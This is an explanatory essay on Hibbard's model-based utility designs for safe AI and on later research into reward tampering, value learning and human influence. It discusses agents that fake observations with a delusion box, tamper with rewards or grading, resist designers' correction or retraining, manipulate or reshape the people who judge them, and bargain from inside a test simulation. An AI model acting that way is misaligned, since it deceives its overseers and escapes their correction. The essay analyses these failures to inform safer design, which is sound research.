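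The figure of 0.5 applies only to permanent delusion. An agent that looks at the lamp just after each draw and uses the box for the next three steps still earns 0.875, because the lamp does not change between draws. Under Hibbard's calculation, the agent has no reason to avoid the box during those steps.

In Hibbard's first example, three on-off variables usually run through a cycle of seven combinations, and the agent sees two of the variables and has to match the third. The rule behind the cycle holds with probability 0.99 at each step. To check that the agent could identify this rule, Hibbard wrote a program that tested 1,458 simple candidate models, and only the true rule fitted the observations. He writes in his book that an honest agent will be right 99 percent of the time, but his equations imply that it would do slightly better, because the hidden variable always equals one of the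 visible ones a step earlier. An agent that never misses an observation is always right, and missing one lowers its chance of being right at the next step to 0.99. If it leaves the box on, it is right only half the time.

### When observation is worth something

Hibbard drew a general explanation from these examples. He argued that an agent must sharpen the probabilities in its utility formula to maximize utility, and that it must keep observing the world to do so. But the formula is linear in those probabilities, so a sharper estimate does not by itself raise expected utility.

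In the John Smith example, he has a 0.9 chance of being healthy, so expected utility is 0.9 if the agent doesn't visit him. If it does visit, it has a 90 percent chance of finding him healthy (utility 1) and a 10 percent chance of finding him ill (utility 0), so expected utility is still 0.9. Now suppose the agent has a drug that cures 80 percent of ill people but makes healthy people ill. Without a visit, its best choice is not to use the drug, and expected utility stays at 0.9. With a visit, it can find out whether Smith is ill and use the drug only if he is, which raises expected utility to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. The visit adds 0.08 because it can change what the agent does.

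Both of Hibbard's examples have this feature, since the agent gets its utility by betting on the state of the world. If the agent instead got a utility of 1 whenever the lamp was on, and could not affect the lamp, its utility would average 0.5 with or without the delusion box.

Under Hibbard's formula, an agent gains nothing by faking an observation, because that doesn't improve its estimate of the real world. It gains from an honest observation only if the information could change a later action. Hibbard does not distinguish these two properties, but his formula supports the first much more broadly than the second. The first matters more for safety, because an agent with a goal in the real world will still observe whenever doing so helps it reach that goal. When observing doesn't help, the agent is indifferent, and a small advantage, such as the electricity saved by switching off a camera,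 would be enough to make it stop.

Hibbard himself noticed one case of this, in which an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world can predict everything and has no further use for observation. In his book, he replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. This means there will always be something to learn, but learning it may not affect any of the agent's decisions.

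In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used diagrams of cause and effect to draw a similar distinction. If an observation can affect an agent's reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. They add that such a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present.

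### Keeping the utility function

Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that an agent with a model-based utility function will not replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy. The proposition assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and that the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement.

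The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent could do strictly better by switching to another program. It scores both programs with its current utility function, so the new one must score higher after at least one possible next observation. But after that observation, the old program would already choose the available combination of an action and a successor program that scores highest under the same function, so the new program cannot score higher.

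Hibbard gave an everyday version in his 2013 note. He wrote that he does not take up methamphetamine because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. Yudkowsky had made the same general point in 2002 as a warning about mistaken goals, but Hibbard used it as a safeguard.

Proposition 4 does not rule out self-delusion, because it holds for any utility function, including one that simply counts observed reward. An agent with that function will keep it and use the delusion box. The safeguard also depends on the assumption about the environment. Ring and Orseau showed that if the environment can rewrite the agent's program, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box can come to behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It already has a perfect reward, and only a change to its program could take that away.

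Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found a weakness in the proposition itself. The proposition shows that at least one of the agent's best policies leaves its program alone, but policies that change the program harmfully might rank equally high. An agent that doesn't foresee how changing its program will affect its later actions would rate these policies the same, and could damage itself by accident. They proved the stronger result that all of an agent's best policies make only harmless changes if it foresees those effects and judges them by its current utility function.

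They illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a command that sets its utility permanently to 1. The agent issues the command if it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, but refuses if it judges by its present one, because its future self would no longer try to win. They point out that even an agent that keeps its goal might fake its observations, by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

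This stability also makes the agent resist designers who try to correct a mistaken goal. Hibbard's book describes a related conflict. As an agent learns more, it should improve its model and the utility function based on it. But an agent that maximizes its current, imperfect utility function may calculate that it should remove those updates from its own design. Hibbard tried to solve this in later designs by separating learning from acting.

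### Later work on reward tampering

In their 2019 study of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues credit Hibbard with the idea of basing rewards on an agent's beliefs about the world, but note that he demonstrated it only for specific cases. They worked out more general conditions. In their test world, an agent gets rewards for moving diamonds to a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. Basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds can solve the problem because the agent starts with a clear view and can later remove the pictures. Training a model to predict future observations therefore encourages it to track the real diamonds. If no observation ever revealed the diamonds' location, the agent's beliefs would not include it.

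A reward function that depends on the agent's model can also fail when the model changes. Suppose an agent represents 90 percent confidence that a diamond is on the left as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function computed from those numbers will now encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that plans for such changes may try to prevent its own retraining. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that instead plans as if its current model will choose all its future actions. It has no incentive to influence later versions of the model, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the agent can exploit errors in how the reward function interprets its beliefs.

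In 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interfered with their own grading. This shows that the problem occurs in practice, but it does not test Hibbard's remedy, which would be difficult to apply to such systems. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found Hibbard's case against wireheading convincing, but objected that someone has to write the utility function by hand in terms of the agent's internal states. If the agent is a neural network, its designers may not be able to tell which states represent John Smith, let alone his health.

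In Everitt and Hutter's alternative, the agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It may take an action only if its model of what its sensors will report and its beliefs about what is truly valuable give the same forecast of the resulting reward. Suppose a chess agent can receive −1, 0 or 1 and has no idea yet which positions are good. If it considers jamming its sensor at 1, the sensor model gives that reward a probability of nearly 1, but its beliefs about value give it only a third, so the agent may not take the action. Designers don't have to identify people and objects inside the model, but they still have to give the agent suitable initial beliefs about what is valuable, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to do that reliably.

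## Learning human values and testing a design before it acts

A model-based utility function gives an agent a goal in the world, but designers still have to supply it. They can specify one man's health with a name and some photographs, but nobody can write down everything that matters to everyone. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard proposed that a machine should learn human values by observing people, and finish a first round of learning before it acts. Yudkowsky's institute gave the paper its prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence.

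### Harmful means to harmless ends

A goal can be dangerous even if it sounds harmless. In an example from Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to compute pi might destroy humanity to get more computers and to remove anyone who could interfere. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic AI drives", and Bostrom called them "instrumental goals". Hibbard prefers "unintended instrumental actions", because the agent has no drives apart from its utility function and takes computers from people only if that raises expected utility.

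In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard illustrates this with a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. It improved greatly once he made it count its own available moves and subtract its opponent's. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and people often found they had only one or two legal moves left. A machine that deals with people might likewise limit their choices, for instance by not mentioning some of them. It might also keep secrets, or make people fall in love with it to influence them.

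Hibbard thought there were too many such actions to block one by one. But if the utility function gives a low value to futures in which people are poor, deceived or dead, the agent has no reason to bring those futures about. The safety of the design therefore depends on getting the values right.

People are bad at describing their own values. Hibbard cited a survey of psychology by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, which describes experiments where men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed over the photograph a man had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had picked it. Hibbard returned to his comparison with language and proposed that a machine learn values statistically, as translation programs learn from real texts. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning values this way takes a powerful AI, and a powerful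 AI is safe only if it already has the right values.

### An agent that only observes

Hibbard's solution was to split the work between two agents. An observing agent watches people for a period set by its designers, then reports the environment model that best explains what it observed, including a model of each person. It takes no other action. Because a model learned without any actions would not show how people respond to an AI, the observing agent also watches people talk with a large number of surrogates, which are separate AI systems of about human ability. In the book, each surrogate talks with one person and never with other surrogates, so none of them can build a model of society as a whole.

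The paper proves that a finite search will find the best model. Suppose a program that lists the past observations is 100 bits long. It fits them perfectly, so a longer program cannot be a better model, because it has a lower prior and cannot fit any better. The agent therefore only has to test programs of up to 100 bits. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of these, even for such a short history, so the proof does not make the search practical.

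A second proof concerns the safety of the observing agent, which scores each model by how well it explains a history that is already over. Its report cannot change that history, so the agent cannot raise its score by reporting a false model. It also does not predict how people will use the report, so it cannot choose a report for its effects. Hibbard admitted that the result may seem obvious, but thought it worth proving because unintended behavior can be subtle.

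The proof assumes that designers build exactly this search, but a practical system would use an approximation, which might behave differently. The proof also does not cover the surrogates, whose safety Hibbard assumes. A smaller version of the chicken-and-egg problem therefore remains, because designers would need a great many safe agents of human ability before they could build one of greater ability. An accurate model of everyone would also be a powerful tool for manipulating people, whatever the motives of the agent that learned it.

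### Who should judge the future

The acting agent gets its utility function from the people in the model. To evaluate a possible future, it could run the model forward to that point and ask the modeled Anna to rate her recent life from 0 to 1. It would do the same for everyone else and average the ratings. It asks the modeled people because there are far too many possible futures for real people to judge. Parents or guardians answer for small children.

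Hibbard's method partly answers Everitt and Hutter's objection that designers may not be able to tell which of an agent's internal states represent a person's health. The designers don't have to understand how the model represents Anna's mind, because the agent can ask her questions in ordinary language.

But if the future Anna does the rating, the agent can raise its utility by changing her. This is a case of corrupting the reward generator, the error Hibbard admitted in his earlier plans. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) explain Daniel Dewey's version of the argument, that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with something that gives rewards more reliably.

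Hibbard's remedy is to let people as they are now judge the future. Suppose plan A gives a town better clinics and buses, and its people would rate the result 0.7 both today and afterwards. Plan B alters their brains so that they will later rate their lives 0.95, but today they would rate that future 0.1. An agent that relies on the later ratings would choose B, but Hibbard's agent would choose A because it relies on today's ratings.

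Today's Anna hasn't lived through the future in question, so the agent can't just ask her how she is feeling. Hibbard would run two copies of the model, one stopped at the present and one at the future. Software connects them so that the present Anna can explore the future by sight and sound before she rates it. He also limited the judges to people who exist at the present, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

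In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of remedy on simple decision problems. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first step −100 but, once changed, would rate each further step +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that uses only his initial ratings will leave him alone, as Hibbard intended.

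The same rule works badly if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, because the AI will then try to keep him one. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that follows his initial wishes makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes. Using present judges therefore removes the AI's incentive to make people easier to please, but the AI may still change people or prevent them from changing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules, and each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the AI so cautious that in many cases it could do nothing.

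### Adding up the ratings

Hibbard knew of no rigorous way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. He limited every rating to the range from 0 to 1 and likened this to "one person, one vote". The comparison is loose, because someone who rates most futures near 0 or 1 will affect the average more than someone who stays near the middle.

A plain average also ignores how the ratings are distributed. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people should choose the rules of society without knowing their own place in it, and that inequalities should most benefit those who are worst off. A strict version of Rawls's view would have the agent maximize the lowest rating. Hibbard rejected that as politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies also help citizens who are not the worst off. It would also let one person who could never be satisfied determine everything the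 agent does.

As a compromise, he passed each rating x through a function f(x) that rises more and more slowly, and averaged the results:

u = Σ f(x) / number of people

One function that fits his description is f(x) = ln(1 + x). Raising someone from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.080 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.054. Hibbard compared the effect to progressive taxation. But two contented people who each gain 0.1 add 0.108, so the agent would still help them rather than one unhappy person. How well the design protects a minority depends on how sharply the function bends. Hibbard did not say how sharply it should bend, and in 2019 he called the weighting "a hack".

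### Would the agent avoid extinction?

Hibbard said he could not prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behavior, but he claimed that none of its unintended instrumental actions would cause human extinction. He reasoned that every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so the utility function will too.

Giving an outcome a low value does not stop an agent from risking it. Suppose one plan is certain to lead to a future that people rate 0.8. Another has a 99 percent chance of a future they rate 0.9 and a 1 percent chance of extinction, which they rate 0. The risky plan has an expected utility of 0.891, higher than 0.8, so the agent chooses it. People might well refuse that gamble, but the agent only asks them to rate the possible futures.

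The claim also requires accurate models of people. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured how people's beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with language models, and had leading models predict those shifts. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the change. Predicting that people would dislike extinction is far easier, but the agent also has to predict how they will react to its plans, and such errors would matter there.

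The display can also sway people's judgment, because people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the classic finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die. In Hibbard's book, the acting agent supplies the software that shows people the future. If it has any freedom in designing that software, it can raise its utility by making bad futures look good. The tour also covers only a short interval, so people could miss a danger that appears later.

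Hibbard named two further limits. First, a person who sees a future does not feel what it would be like to live in it. A woman touring a future in which she has constant back pain, for example, sees herself at a desk but does not feel the pain. Second, human values may not meet the conditions for a utility function, for instance because a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Finally, the agent's goal changes over time because Hibbard wanted it to relearn people's values periodically. Nobody today, he reasoned, would want a machine to run the world by the prejudices of past centuries. His proof that an agent keeps its utility function does not cover these changes, because the designers build them in rather than letting the agent choose them. Each update also consults people whom the agent has already affected. If its work makes people more tolerant of surveillance, those consulted at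 the next update will approve more of it, even though the agent never aimed at that result.

### An agent that models itself

Chapter 8 of Hibbard's book tries to deal with these updates and with the limits of real computers. An agent with limited computing power has to approximate its equations, and would do better with more power. It can't calculate how much better by simulating a larger version of itself, because the simulation would need the larger computer. A chess program has the same problem, but it can estimate the benefit of a faster machine from its record of how much its results improved each time it searched more moves ahead.

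Hibbard's self-modeling agent works in a similar way. For each past action, it adds up the discounted ratings of what followed. It learns a program that predicts these totals and chooses the action with the highest prediction. The ratings come from people as they were just before each action, so the agent learns to predict the results of a goal that changes as people do. Hibbard had noticed that his earlier agents could have reason to remove the goal updates from their own design, and he argued that this agent has less reason to do so.

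Using a new set of judges for each action brings back the agent's incentive to alter them, so Hibbard added a filter. Suppose the judges before an action would rate the following year 0.5, but the judges at the end of that year rate it 0.8. Both groups are rating the same events, so the extra 0.3 comes from a change in the judges, and the agent gives the action a value of 0. The strictest version of the filter rejects an action if the judges become easier to please at any later time, while two milder versions look at the average change or the trend.

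The filter cannot distinguish manipulation from education. People who learn to read may rate a town with a library more highly than before, and the agent would then record the reading lessons as worthless. Yet Hibbard hoped that such machines would improve education and that better-educated people would agree more about the common good. The filter also attributes every later change in the judges to the action, including changes that would have happened anyway.

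The book adds a second stage to the original design. After the observing agent has finished, the designers make the self-modeling agent try out improvements to itself and expose it to damage, so that it learns how these affect its results. They also make it take some actions at random, which can help against a rival able to predict it. In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a predictable player always loses, while one who chooses at random wins half the time. The agent chooses all its own actions only in the third stage.

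Hibbard wanted the agent to keep to its designers' intention as it grew, but he had no proof that it would. His earlier proof assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility exactly, which an agent that approximates cannot do. He suggested estimating the probability of failure instead, and letting the agent act only when the estimated errors fall below a set threshold. He also advised against a built-in rule requiring the agent to acquire more computers, since it might then take them from people. At the end of the chapter he listed eight parts of his proposal and warned that anything so complex probably contains errors.

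### Testing in a simulated world

In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard proposed testing AI designs by using the observing agent's model as a simulated world. Designers place a proposed agent in this world, with a goal defined entirely within it, and run the simulation to a fixed end time. They repeat this to get a range of possible futures. They explore the results in a system that combines Google Earth with Hibbard's own weather software, moving across the map and back and forth in time. They can also calculate statistics, such as measures of people's health and wealth.

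The simulation shows designers what an agent with a given utility function would try to bring about. Hibbard did not expect it to forecast the future accurately. This partly answers Yudkowsky's warning that a dangerous machine will behave well until it is strong enough to win, because the agent can become that strong in a simulation and designers can safely see what it does next. But the method is better at revealing a bad goal than a bad model, because if the model wrongly predicts that people will enjoy a certain future, the simulated people will enjoy it too.

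The agent might work out that it is in a simulation and leave a message offering to work for its viewers in the real world if they change the simulation in its favor. Hibbard therefore required each run to finish before anyone looks at it. He also set the agent's utility to zero after the end time, so that it has nothing to gain from a later bargain. This cutoff distorts its behavior near the end, so designers should run the simulation past the period they care about. Hibbard did not claim to have settled these issues completely. He thought the greatest risk was that the people running the tests would be tempted to release the agent for their own benefit, even if it made them no offer.

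### Russell's design and changing preferences

In 2019 Hibbard compared his prize-winning paper, by then "largely forgotten", with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behavior. Hibbard found all three principles in his own design and saw the agreement as a form of vindication. Both men imagined a separate model of each person's preferences. Russell suggested showing people films of possible future lives, while Hibbard had proposed interactive tours.

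Hibbard acknowledged that not citing research on inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out from someone's actions what they are trying to achieve, was a weakness. For example, a machine might infer from a commuter's daily choice of a slow, quiet train that she values quiet more than speed. Hibbard writes that the observing agent will learn people's values as part of its model, but this research offers actual methods for doing so.

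The match on uncertainty is less close than Hibbard suggested, because his observing agent keeps only the most probable model. That model can assign probabilities to different values a person might hold, but the agent discards every other model, including some that may be almost as probable.

Hibbard also agreed with Russell's warning against using AI to engineer human preferences. He left open how people today would value futures in which their own values had changed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied a related problem with a mathematical model. Each person has an AI assistant with a picture of that person's values, which is always slightly out of date. The assistant pulls the person back toward this picture, while changing conditions pull the other way. In the simplest case, people's values lag behind conditions by this many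 time steps:

lag = (a + r) / (r × w)

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, r is how fast it updates its picture of people's values, and w is how fast people adapt on their own. If w is 0.05 and the assistant has no influence, the lag is 20 steps. With a and r both at 0.1, the lag doubles to 40. Raising r to 0.5 brings it down to 24. This supports Hibbard's decision to have the agent keep relearning people's values. But the model assumes that some set of values is best for each moment, and it does not cover an assistant that deliberately changes people.

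Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) found in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that an AI can shift people's priorities even when it is instructed not to recommend anything. They had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text. Those who had talked with an AI then gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference from the control group was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next task.

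Hibbard's surrogates would talk with people throughout the observation period, so the values the observing agent learns could partly reflect those conversations. Brief shifts might cancel out over a long record if they went in different directions, but all three AI systems in this study moved people the same way.
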